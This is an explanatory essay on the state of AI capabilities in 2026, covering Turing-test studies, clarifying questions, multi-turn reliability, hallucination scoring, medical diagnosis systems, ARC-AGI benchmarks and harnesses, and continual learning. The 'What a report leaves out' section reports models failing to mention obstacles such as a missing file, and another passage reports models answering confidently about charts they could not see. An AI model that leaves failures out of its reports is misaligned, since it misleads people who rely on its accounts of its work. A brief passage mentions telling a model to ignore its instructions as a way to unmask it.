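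A model with a good general foundation can need fairly little new data. Google DeepMind (2026) said in July that an earlier model, designed to run on the robot itself, could adapt to a completely new robot body with a few hours of data. New skills can require more data. A roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* explains that a person usually guides the robot through a task hundreds of times before the model can do it alone. By collecting more demonstrations, the company Physical Intelligence got robots to insert a key and spread peanut butter using only cameras, though he had expected both tasks to require force sensors.

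That result suggests that machines can watch what happens to objects and learn some of what people know by touch. Physical data is still needed, because those demonstrations contain what a written recipe leaves out, such as the angle of the knife and how the bread moves under it. Soft materials remain difficult even with such data. People rarely need more instruction than "fold them in half" to fold trousers, but Gemini Robotics 2.5 still fails in six out of ten attempts.

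## How good the conversation is

A system that understands the physical world also has to understand the people it works for. A robot that folds trousers perfectly still needs to know which pair to fold. Fluency is the easiest conversational skill to notice, and language models acquired it first. It is much harder to tell from a short chat whether a model can work out what someone means, ask for missing facts, stay consistent and report truthfully.

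### Five minutes with a stranger

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test of machine intelligence based on typed conversation. An interrogator talks to a person and a machine at the same time and has to decide which is human, while both try to convince the interrogator that they are. Jones and Bergen ran this three-party version with 126 psychology students and 158 online workers (*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, 2025). Each game lasted up to five minutes, and the interrogator saw both conversations side by side.

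GPT-4.5 and Llama-3.1-405B each played with two prompts. One contained little more than an instruction to convince the interrogator that the model was human. The other also described a persona, a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who leaves out full stops, mostly answers in fewer than five words and doesn't know much about the world. Both prompts included recent news, and the software delayed each message to imitate reading and typing. For comparison, Jones and Bergen also tested GPT-4o and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules.

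| System | Share of games in which interrogators picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of the games, so it matched their idea of a person better than the real people did. If they had been unable to tell the two apart, they would have picked it about half the time. Their verdicts did separate the model from the people, because an observer who reversed every verdict would have been right in 73% of the games.

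The persona gives very short answers and pretends to know little, which would make it a bad assistant but helps it pass as human. Short answers leave little room for mistakes, and people expect an AI to be well informed. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Small talk was also what the octopus in Bender and Koller's story handled well. Interrogators did best when they said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions, but few tried either.

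Jones and Bergen say the test measures humanlikeness and doesn't directly measure intelligence. They suggest trying longer games, expert interrogators and rewards for correct verdicts. Their result is good evidence that a language model can hold a casual conversation for five minutes, but it doesn't show that the model can find out what somebody wants.

### Common ground

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) defines common ground as the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people in a conversation share. They have to keep building it as they talk. Suppose a manager says, "Book the big room for the visitors." Her assistant might ask, "The ones from Oslo?", which is a clarification. If he books the wrong room, she might say, "No, I meant the one upstairs," which is a repair. Even a plain "OK" adds to their common ground, because she then knows that he thinks he has understood.

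Linguists call this process grounding. But it is separate from Harnad's problem of how words come to refer to things, because two people can know exactly what "room" means and still have different rooms in mind.

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, used a language model to label moves such as clarifications and follow-up questions in logs from two chatbot services, after checking its labels against their own on a small sample. Users clarified in 6% of their turns and the chatbots in 2%. Users asked roughly 16 times as many follow-up questions as the chatbots did. The chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, and users had to correct a misunderstanding in 18% of theirs. On one of the services, the chance that a user's message tried to fix a problem rose from 12% to 30% if their previous message had also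 tried to fix one.

The comparison between users and chatbots is a little unfair, because the two have different jobs. Shaikh and colleagues also analysed conversations in which a person played the assistant, and these human assistants clarified in 2% of their turns, the same rate as the chatbots. But their users corrected them in only 3% of turns, and the assistants said too much in only 5%. The tasks differed, so easier requests may explain some of the gap with the chatbots. Still, the number of questions an assistant asks seems to matter less than whether it asks when it needs to.

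Whether to ask or guess depends on what a mistake would cost. If p is the chance that the assistant's best guess is right, C the cost of a wrong guess and Q the cost of asking, a question that would settle the matter is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × C > Q

An assistant that asked clarifying questions about everything would be as annoying as one that never asked any. If a question takes the user ten seconds to answer and a wrong flight booking takes an hour to fix, the assistant should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 360. If the user only wants a short poem and would spend a minute reading the wrong one, the threshold is 1 in 6.

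Shaikh and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,740 real opening messages to test this judgement. Some, such as "I need to remove a heart", needed a clarifying question or a follow-up, and others could be answered directly. Models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%, worse than the 33% expected from guessing. They responded correctly to 96% of the messages that needed no question, but to only about 2% of those that needed one.

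This reflects the models' habits more than their abilities. A small Llama model scored 54% when a separate predictor flagged messages likely to cause trouble and the software told the model to ask a question. The benchmark also penalises some reasonable behaviour. The expected reply to "What causes tailbone pain?" is a question, although many people would prefer a list of common causes followed by a question.

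### The same task, one piece at a time

A model that guesses instead of asking has to recover when the missing information arrives. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this by giving models the same task in two ways. In one version, the model received the whole problem at once:

- Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. How long will it take?

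In the other, a second language model played the user and revealed at most one fact per message. It first asked how long Jay would take to get ready for the snowball fight, and might mention the melting last. A model that answers before then will give three hours. Once the user adds that 8 snowballs melt each hour, the model has to discard that answer and work out that Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours.

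Laban and colleagues turned 600 instructions into conversations like this, covering programming, database queries, software commands, arithmetic, table captions and summaries. They tested 15 models, with ten runs for each instruction. Scores averaged 39% lower when the information arrived in pieces. The rewording explained little of the drop, because models that received all the pieces in a single message kept 95% of their original performance.

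To see whether the models had lost ability or just consistency, Laban and colleagues compared good and bad runs on the same instruction:

A = 90th percentile of the scores

U = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. These figures need careful interpretation because four of the six tasks scored answers only as right or wrong. On those tasks, a model that succeeds in three runs out of ten gets the same aptitude score as one that succeeds every time. The results do show that models could often still solve the problem on a good run.

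The transcripts suggest that the bad runs went wrong because models proposed complete solutions too early, filled gaps with assumptions and kept relying on them, and gave too much weight to the first and last messages. The two models that reason before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did about as badly as the others, possibly because their longer replies left more room for assumptions.

Repeating the user's earlier messages helped somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93% when it got the full instruction at once and 59% when it got the instruction in pieces. The score was 65% when every message repeated all the earlier facts, and 77% when a single reminder at the end repeated everything. Forgetting therefore can't be the whole problem, since GPT-4o still did worse with all the facts repeated than it did with the full instruction and no earlier conversation.

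The simulated user was more cooperative than most people, because it never changed its mind and always supplied enough information eventually. On the other hand, few people reveal their requirements so slowly, and the model had no warning that more facts were coming. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still became much less reliable even when Laban and colleagues split some instructions into only two messages.

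### How newer models do

Laban's team later repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported in February 2026 that the drop in accuracy had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and that some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran the same kind of test on five models in September 2026. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points out of 100 when the information came in pieces, and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4. These losses are much smaller than those in the 2025 test, but some of the improvement must come from differences between the two tests, because GPT-4o lost 19.3 points in this one and about 28 in the original. Luna's loss was about 30% smaller than GPT-4o's in the same test. Grok had the best score with complete instructions but not the smallest loss, so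 skill at answering single questions doesn't guarantee skill in conversation.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies mislead it. They took finished conversations, replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose by only 2.7 points, because the change helped some tasks and harmed others. Scores for software commands rose by 22 points, while scores for programming fell by 13. Removing earlier replies gets rid of wrong guesses about commands, but it may also remove parts of a half-finished program that the model still needs.

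Another experiment replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the final result. Some of these improvements were probably luck, since each conversation had several replies to try and the models didn't always give the same answer twice. But a check on 40 conversations with one small model, Qwen3-14B, still found an average gain of 8 points over running the conversation again.

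Looking up documents during the conversation doesn't remove the problem either. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that every document-search method it tested did worse on average when the question arrived in pieces. Splitting up a question changes what the search finds, even if the pieces contain the same information.

Other tests measure consistency more directly. Scale AI's MultiChallenge checks whether models keep following earlier instructions, remember what the user told them and avoid contradicting themselves. GPT-5 scored 63%, and the open-weight model DeepSeek V3.1 scored 46%. None of these tests includes GPT-6 Astra or its successors, which may do considerably better. Each test also covers only one conversation, so none measures whether a system remembers a user the following week.

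### Questioning a patient

A patient's first complaint rarely settles the diagnosis, so doctors have to gather more facts. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a test of this skill. The doctor or AI system starts with a short description, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to give a diagnosis. A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. If someone orders a test that the original case doesn't mention, the Gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the case.

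Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, choose tests, weigh the cost of those tests and challenge the leading theory before the panel commits to a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reported in October that the system diagnosed 83% of the journal cases correctly, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. According to 박's Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026), physicians without reference materials got 22% of the journal cases right.

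Most of the skill was already in the language models, and the panel helped them use it with less spending on tests. In the 2025 version of the study, the panel raised the accuracy of various companies' models by an average of 11 percentage points. With o3, a strong model for its time, it raised accuracy only from about 79% to 80% but cut the estimated cost of testing by 70%. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch's coverage, notes that much of the later improvement also came from stronger underlying models. The best results came with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

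The physicians were also at a disadvantage because they were generalists working alone, while hospitals usually give cases this hard to specialists or teams. The journal publishes its cases with their diagnoses, so a model's training data may include some of them. This is probably less of a problem for the emergency cases, which came from hospital admissions data.

The larger limitation is that no real patients took part. A Gatekeeper gives a clear answer to a clear question, but a patient may forget a symptom, play down their drinking or describe chest pain as indigestion. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which should show how much this matters.

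Microsoft's test and the snowball test put the model in different positions, which may explain their different results. In Microsoft's test, the task makes clear that information is missing, and the model chooses what to ask and when to answer. In Laban's, the user controls when the facts arrive, and the model has to wait without being told to. Language models can be very good at gathering information when a task tells them to, and still jump to conclusions when a casual request doesn't.

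Models also have more trouble answering a series of questions from a patient than answering one. On *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark of real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75 to 59 at the first follow-up, and GPT-4o's fell from 58 to 50. Follow-up questions may be harder than opening ones, so these drops are weaker evidence that models handle conversation poorly than drops on identical tasks would be.

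### Confident mistakes

When language models lack the answer to a question, they often state something false instead of responding "I don't know." Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech explained in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) how both pretraining and later training encourage this.

Some facts follow no pattern. A network can learn spelling rules from examples, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The share of facts that appear once is a good estimate of how many similar facts never appear, and for those the model produces a plausible guess.

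Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage it. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so even a wild guess has a better expected score than honesty. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. The expected score for an answer with probability p of being right is then

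p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs three points, and a model that is only 60% sure should decline to answer.

OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that models find hard, show how much the scoring matters:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
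| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

By the usual measure, o4-mini is slightly better. If each mistake lost a point, o4-mini would score −51 and GPT-5-thinking-mini −4. Anyone relying on the answers would be much better off with GPT-5-thinking-mini.

Error rates also depend heavily on what people ask and whether the model can look things up. In August 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* reported that, on typical ChatGPT requests with web search available, about 4.8% of GPT-5's answers contained a major factual error when it reasoned first, compared with 22% for o3. These figures are more than a year old, and current models probably make fewer mistakes.

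### What a report leaves out

A model that works on long tasks also has to report honestly on its own work. In 2025 OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts and asked models to answer anyway. According to the company, o3 gave confident answers about the missing charts 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

That improvement has not carried over to every kind of report. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

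An omission can be harder to catch than a false statement. Suppose a manager asks a model for the total sales of five shops, and one shop's file is missing. If the model reports, "The files add up to $412,000," a fact-checker could confirm that total from the other four files, but the manager would still think it covered all five shops.

OpenAI says instructions added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. As with clarifying questions, the models can often do the right thing when instructed to. A developer can also have a program compare the finished report with the record of what the agent did. That program could easily flag a file that failed to open, but would have more trouble with a problem that produced no error message, such as a file that opened normally but contained last year's sales.

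## Working out an unfamiliar environment

In an unfamiliar situation with no instructions and nobody to ask, a person or a machine has to learn how things work by trying them out. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that intelligence consists of learning new things like this efficiently, and he has designed a series of three tests to measure it. For years, language models' low scores on these tests were among the best evidence that they only retrieve what they have stored. By December 2026 the leading models had near-perfect scores on all three, although their scores on the newest test depended heavily on the software around them.

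### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes skill at a task from how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Developers can raise a system's skill by giving it more practice. A program that plays a card game perfectly after ten million games may be unable to learn any other game, while a person who plays it passably after ten minutes can probably learn the next one just as fast. By Chollet's standard the person is more intelligent, even though the program would win the card game. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

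Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, is a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with the colour of its outline. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorised answers don't help. The solver needs only basic ideas such as objects and symmetry.

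Language models' scores rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet quoted in Willison (2024). The *ARC-AGI-3* paper attributes these low scores to the limits of base models, meaning models that answer without reasoning first. It argues that they can retrieve patterns from their training data and interpolate between them, but can't handle a new kind of task, even an elementary one.

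In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, scored 75.7% on the ARC-AGI puzzles, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. It had trained on the public puzzles, but the test used private ones. François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, called the result "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models". He no longer argued that every system built on a language model could only retrieve what it had learned.

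Models took little longer to do well on a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reported a score of 3% for o3 in May 2025. By that December, ARC Prize had measured 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, and in July 2026 GPT-5.6 reached 92.5%. People average about 60% on these puzzles, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The human score of 100% often shown beside the models' results means only that at least one person solved each puzzle.

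ARC Prize suspected that training on similar puzzles explained part of the rise. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the number codes for colours in ARC puzzles, although the prompt had mentioned neither the codes nor ARC. Developers can also have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers with a program and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. Specialised training can achieve a lot, even with a small network. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions a network of 76 million weights, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 competition's public leaderboard.

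### A game without instructions

*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objected that the earlier ARC-AGI puzzles were a very specific kind of problem, which a system could solve without exploring anything. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched on March 25, 2026, replaces them with 135 small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing on the grid changes until the player acts, and nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. A model's instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest covers how to submit a move.

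In ls20, a public game in which the player has three lives, pressing keys at random wins the first level about once in 355 attempts. ARC Prize allows this rate because the first level serves as a tutorial. Its limit for random play was otherwise one win in 10,000 attempts.

An invented game illustrates what a player has to work out. The first key press moves a blue square up one cell. Another moves it left until a grey line stops it, so grey probably blocks movement. The square turns red when it touches a red patch. A blue square loses a life if it enters the red gap in the grey line, but a red square passes through. The player has to guess that the way out lies beyond the gap, and can't confirm this until the level ends. The next level might have two patches and two gaps, so that the order in which the player uses them matters.

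ARC Prize tried each game on ten members of the public and considered only those that at least two of them completed at the first attempt. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. For each level, a model's score depends on how many actions it used, a, compared with the number used by the middle-ranked person who finished that level, h:

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A model that completes the first three levels at the human pace and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it completes the same levels with twice as many actions, it scores 10%, so a model can make a good deal of progress and still get a low score.

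The human score of 100% is also misleading. It means that people can solve every game, but OpenAI estimated from the published records that the average tester would have scored 48%.

### From under 1% to 100%

At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* described three common ways models failed. They noticed what an action did but didn't turn it into a general rule, mistook the game for one they knew from training, or completed a level without learning why they had succeeded. According to Karten's *Continual Harness*, the best verified score at the end of June was still only 1.5%, by Claude Opus 4.8.

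Scores then rose extremely fast. These come from private games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models:

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Minimal harness | Company's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
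| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The December figures are from Faisal, except the last, 97.7% for Fable 5.2, which is from ARC Prize. ARC Prize doesn't name the harness, but the score must come from the second condition because it is well above the model's score in the first.

GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Other models remained far behind. In October a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3's games, so a model that is good at finding the rule in a given set of examples may still be poor at working out which examples to look for.

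### What the harness keeps between moves

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained in July why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. After every move, the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning, leaving only its past moves and some brief notes. In the invented game, the model might reason at length that grey blocks movement, and on the next move see only that it had pressed "left". It would then have to work out again what grey meant.

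The harness also removed the oldest messages once the text exceeded 175,000 characters. A 64-by-64 grid takes at least 4,096 characters to write out, so at most about 42 grids fit within the limit. One level of the public game vc33 takes a person about 50 actions. A model could therefore lose the beginning of a level before reaching the end.

OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and, instead of deleting old messages, used compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue from the summary. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than its leaderboard score indicated. But the weights and games were the same, so the gain must have come from the changed settings, apart from any luck in the runs.

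ARC Prize now reports results under two conditions. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which preserve the model's reasoning between moves and compact long conversations. This is closer to the conditions for human testers, who could remember their earlier thinking. The Standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, and it produces notes that people can read, unlike the reasoning saved by the Provider Adapter harness.

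With the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum effort, while the cost of the test fell from $48,090 to $26,098 because the model needed fewer moves. With the adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every setting from medium upwards. The model probably spent much of the extra reasoning with the Standard harness recovering what it had already worked out.

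The Standard harness also tests how well a model takes notes. Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points when both had to rely on notes, but finished slightly behind it when both could keep their reasoning. A model that is very good at working out rules can still do badly if it doesn't write them down.

### Harnesses that build a copy of the game

Some researchers gave models much more than a memory. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a harness called NOOA in which the model writes and runs Python code, saves what it learns, and builds a program that imitates the game. Each time it submits a group of moves, it also has to predict the result, so that every group serves as an experiment. These are all results for GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games:

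| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| Reasoning kept and long conversations compacted | 38.3% |
| NOOA | 85.1% |

Retrodict, another entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, makes the model check each proposed rule against every frame recorded so far before it makes another move. In the invented game, the rule "red gaps are deadly" would fail as soon as the record contained a red square passing through a red gap. Retrodict's reported score on the public games was 99.9%. Both designs resemble the hybrid systems that combine a language model with a separate checker, except that the language model writes much of the checker during the game.

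A memory and a code editor don't guarantee success, though. In May, ARC Prize tested a version of the agent software OpenClaw that had both, and it scored 5.2%.

In the best-known harness result, NVIDIA (2026) announced in August that its agent system, AVO, had raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. AVO adds tools, a lasting memory and a supervisor that can intervene when progress stalls. NVIDIA had previously used the same agent to speed up programs for graphics chips. The comparison probably mixes two sets of games. The 100% covers all 183 levels of the 25 public games, but the 30% matches the 30.16% that Opus 5 scored in ARC Prize's own tests, which use private games.

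This is hard to correct for because ARC Prize described the public games as easier than the private ones at launch, but describes them as harder in its current testing policy. GPT-5.6 Sol's July scores, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones, fit the earlier description. AVO very likely helped Opus 5 a great deal, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

A more serious problem with public games is that developers can study them. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. It also hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and left it at 0% on another. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) acknowledges that only testing on private games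 can show whether its tools are general or have adapted to the public set.

### Learning inside the context window

The Provider Adapter supplies no strategy for playing games, so Astra had to find its own. ARC Prize observed that it turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic world models. It wrote down the mechanics as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. For the invented game, such notes might read:

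- touch patch(red) → sq = red
- gap(red): pass if sq = red, else lives − 1
- plan: patch, gap, exit

This replaces a grid of 4,096 cells with the position and colour of one square and the number of lives left. The model can then work out the effect of ten moves in a few lines instead of predicting ten complete grids. The notes contain states, actions and transitions, so they are a world model in the strict sense. Astra stated its rules explicitly and used them to plan, whereas the network that Vafa and colleagues trained on planetary orbits never arrived at Newton's law.

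None of this changed Astra's weights. Everything it learned about a game was in the context window or in the reasoning the harness saved. Sutton had objected that a deployed language model doesn't learn from events that contradict its predictions. Astra evidently did learn from such events within a game, because it could not otherwise have finished in so few moves.

Much smaller systems can learn in this way too. ARC Prize also runs a competition in which agents play private games without internet access. In July, Tufa Labs won the first interim award for an agent that was built on a model with 27 billion weights and played by writing and running Python. The team found that its hand-designed tools made the model worse, and that the gains came from better models and from letting them see the board as an image. Tufa Labs won the competition in December with a score of 72.56%.

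*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. It used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion weights, compressed to run on a single graphics card for nine hours. Each agent tested a guess about the rules with a short series of moves, then recorded the result in files. These files listed confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, and the agent could still read them after the original text had left the context window.

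The agents learned each test game from context and files alone, and no weights changed in response to the games. However, one of the submissions Frieder selected for the games switched after six hours to weights already trained with reinforcement learning, so some of the agents' skill at learning games may have come from earlier practice.

### What produced the scores

GPT-5.6 Sol improved on the public games after OpenAI changed two settings that contained no information about how to play, which shows that a model can score low despite already having the relevant ability. The Duke result supports the same conclusion for an older model, Opus 4.6, which could read the grids and choose good moves once it had a suitable harness.

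That doesn't mean all the models could do it from the start. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a harness that kept only its notes, far above GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with its reasoning intact, although the two figures come from different games. The model and the harness both contributed to the rise. A harness such as NOOA also contains some of its designers' intelligence, because they decided the model should make predictions and test them. The Provider Adapter contains much less, so its designers' intelligence doesn't explain Astra's 99.9%.

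Training aimed at such games is harder to rule out. The 25 public games had been available for more than five months when OpenAI released Astra, and ARC Prize warns that developers could generate large numbers of imitations to train on. Three companies went from low to nearly perfect scores within a few months, which could be because they all started training on such games or because they all fixed the same memory problem. ARC Prize designed the private games to differ from the public ones and forbids companies from retaining them, though it acknowledges that some leakage is possible over time.

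Some evidence suggests a more general ability. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a commercial game released after the model's training data ended. The game has a well-known predecessor, so the model could have drawn on knowledge of that.

Even if developers did train on imitations, a model would still have to discover the rules of each private game during play. It would have practised learning rules rather than memorised them. That practice matters under Chollet's definition, but the score counts only the actions taken in the game itself. A model that had practised on a million similar games and a person who had never seen one would get the same score for the same number of moves. By that measure, which leaves out prior experience, Astra learns these games as efficiently as people do.

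The claim that language models can only retrieve therefore no longer holds for systems that reason and can keep their reasoning. It may still hold for base models, which were still doing poorly even on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. ARC Prize now makes the narrower criticism that models reason well only in fields where they have enough knowledge and a reliable way to check answers. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, will focus on inventing new ideas.

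The games are also very different from real environments such as kitchens and hospitals. Each game is an abstract grid that changes only when the player moves, and its designers made sure a person could work out the rules in about 20 minutes. A real environment keeps changing while the system chooses an action, and some actions can't be undone. GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% on the private games, still failed in more than a third of its attempts to control a simulated humanoid robot.

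## Keeping what is learned after training

An agent loses what it learned about an ARC-AGI-3 game once the software clears its context window and its notes. That hardly matters for a game, but an employee has to remember lessons from one day to the next.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel objected that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and a job contains hundreds of such small tasks, so building a training programme for each would cost more than it saved, while a new employee just needs someone to point out a few mistakes.

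Patel also pointed out that AI companies were spending heavily to train models to use web browsers and Excel. If models will soon learn on the job, he argued, this spending is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not imminent. Patel accepts that teaching a common tool like Excel once to a model that millions of people use is cheaper than having every copy learn it separately, which weakens his argument. The argument is much stronger for knowledge specific to one workplace, which no developer can train into a model in advance.

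### Why new learning damages old skills

Continuing to train a model while it is in use could let it retain new information, but training a network on something new can erase what it learned earlier. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

For example, a network with only two weights might estimate a café bill by adding a weight for coffee and a weight for cake. It first learns that a coffee and a cake cost £6, and training raises both weights equally from zero to 3. It then learns that a coffee alone costs £2. Its estimate is £3, so training lowers the coffee weight to 2. The cake weight stays at 3 because there is no cake on this bill. The estimate for a coffee is now right, but the estimate for a coffee and a cake has fallen from £6 to £5.

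In a network this simple, a training step on the new task changes the old answer by

change = η × (t − y) × (x_old · x_new)

Here η is the size of the step, t is the correct new answer and y is the network's estimate. The last term measures how much the two inputs overlap. In the café example, the change is 1 × (2 − 3) × 1 = −1. Learning one task would not affect another if the two had no overlap, but in a language model most skills share weights with many others.

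Weights of 2 and 4 would get both bills right. Training on coffee alone doesn't find them, because the loss doesn't measure the error on cake. Alternating between the two bills, a remedy called replay, shrinks the error on the first from £1 to 50p, then to 25p, and so on. *Episodic Memory in Lifelong Language Learning* (de Masson d'Autume, Ruder and colleagues, 2019) used replay on a language model and found that storing a random 10% to 50% of the old examples worked almost as well as storing them all.

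Another remedy is to add weights. A third weight of −1 that applies only to bills without cake would correct the price of a coffee without changing the old estimate of £6. According to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), researchers identified the forgetting problem in 1989, and by 2017 they had tried replay, extra weights and penalties for changing old weights.

### Leaving the weights alone

Keeping everything in the context window avoids the problem. A model can use a new fact in the window immediately, and usually without the reversal curse. But the window has a limit. Someone who reads and writes 20,000 words a day gets through 5 million in a working year, several times what fits in a window of a million tokens.

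Notes last longer, but someone or something must choose what to write down. Codex used to rely on compaction, summarizing its earlier work whenever the context window filled up. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, each summary could lose details such as why a fix had failed. With Astra, Codex can instead keep notes across windows and search the earlier windows, so it can recover a test result it never wrote down.

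A saved note can also do harm when the agent applies it to the wrong task. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested this with repeated rounds of code repair. Retrieving only the notes saved from the same kind of task raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816. In 27 further comparisons, this method beat a memory shared by all tasks by 0.063 and an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055, so the shared memory did slightly worse than never updating.

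Mistakes in an agent's notes also spread to later tasks. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* found that when a new task resembles a saved one, agents tend to produce much the same output as before, including any errors. If an agent misreads an email and notes that a client pays in dollars, it may get every later invoice for that client wrong. Some systems therefore tidy their notes while the agent is idle. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this "dreaming" and describes a version that records each proposed change so people can inspect it.

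### Retraining, and weights that change at different speeds

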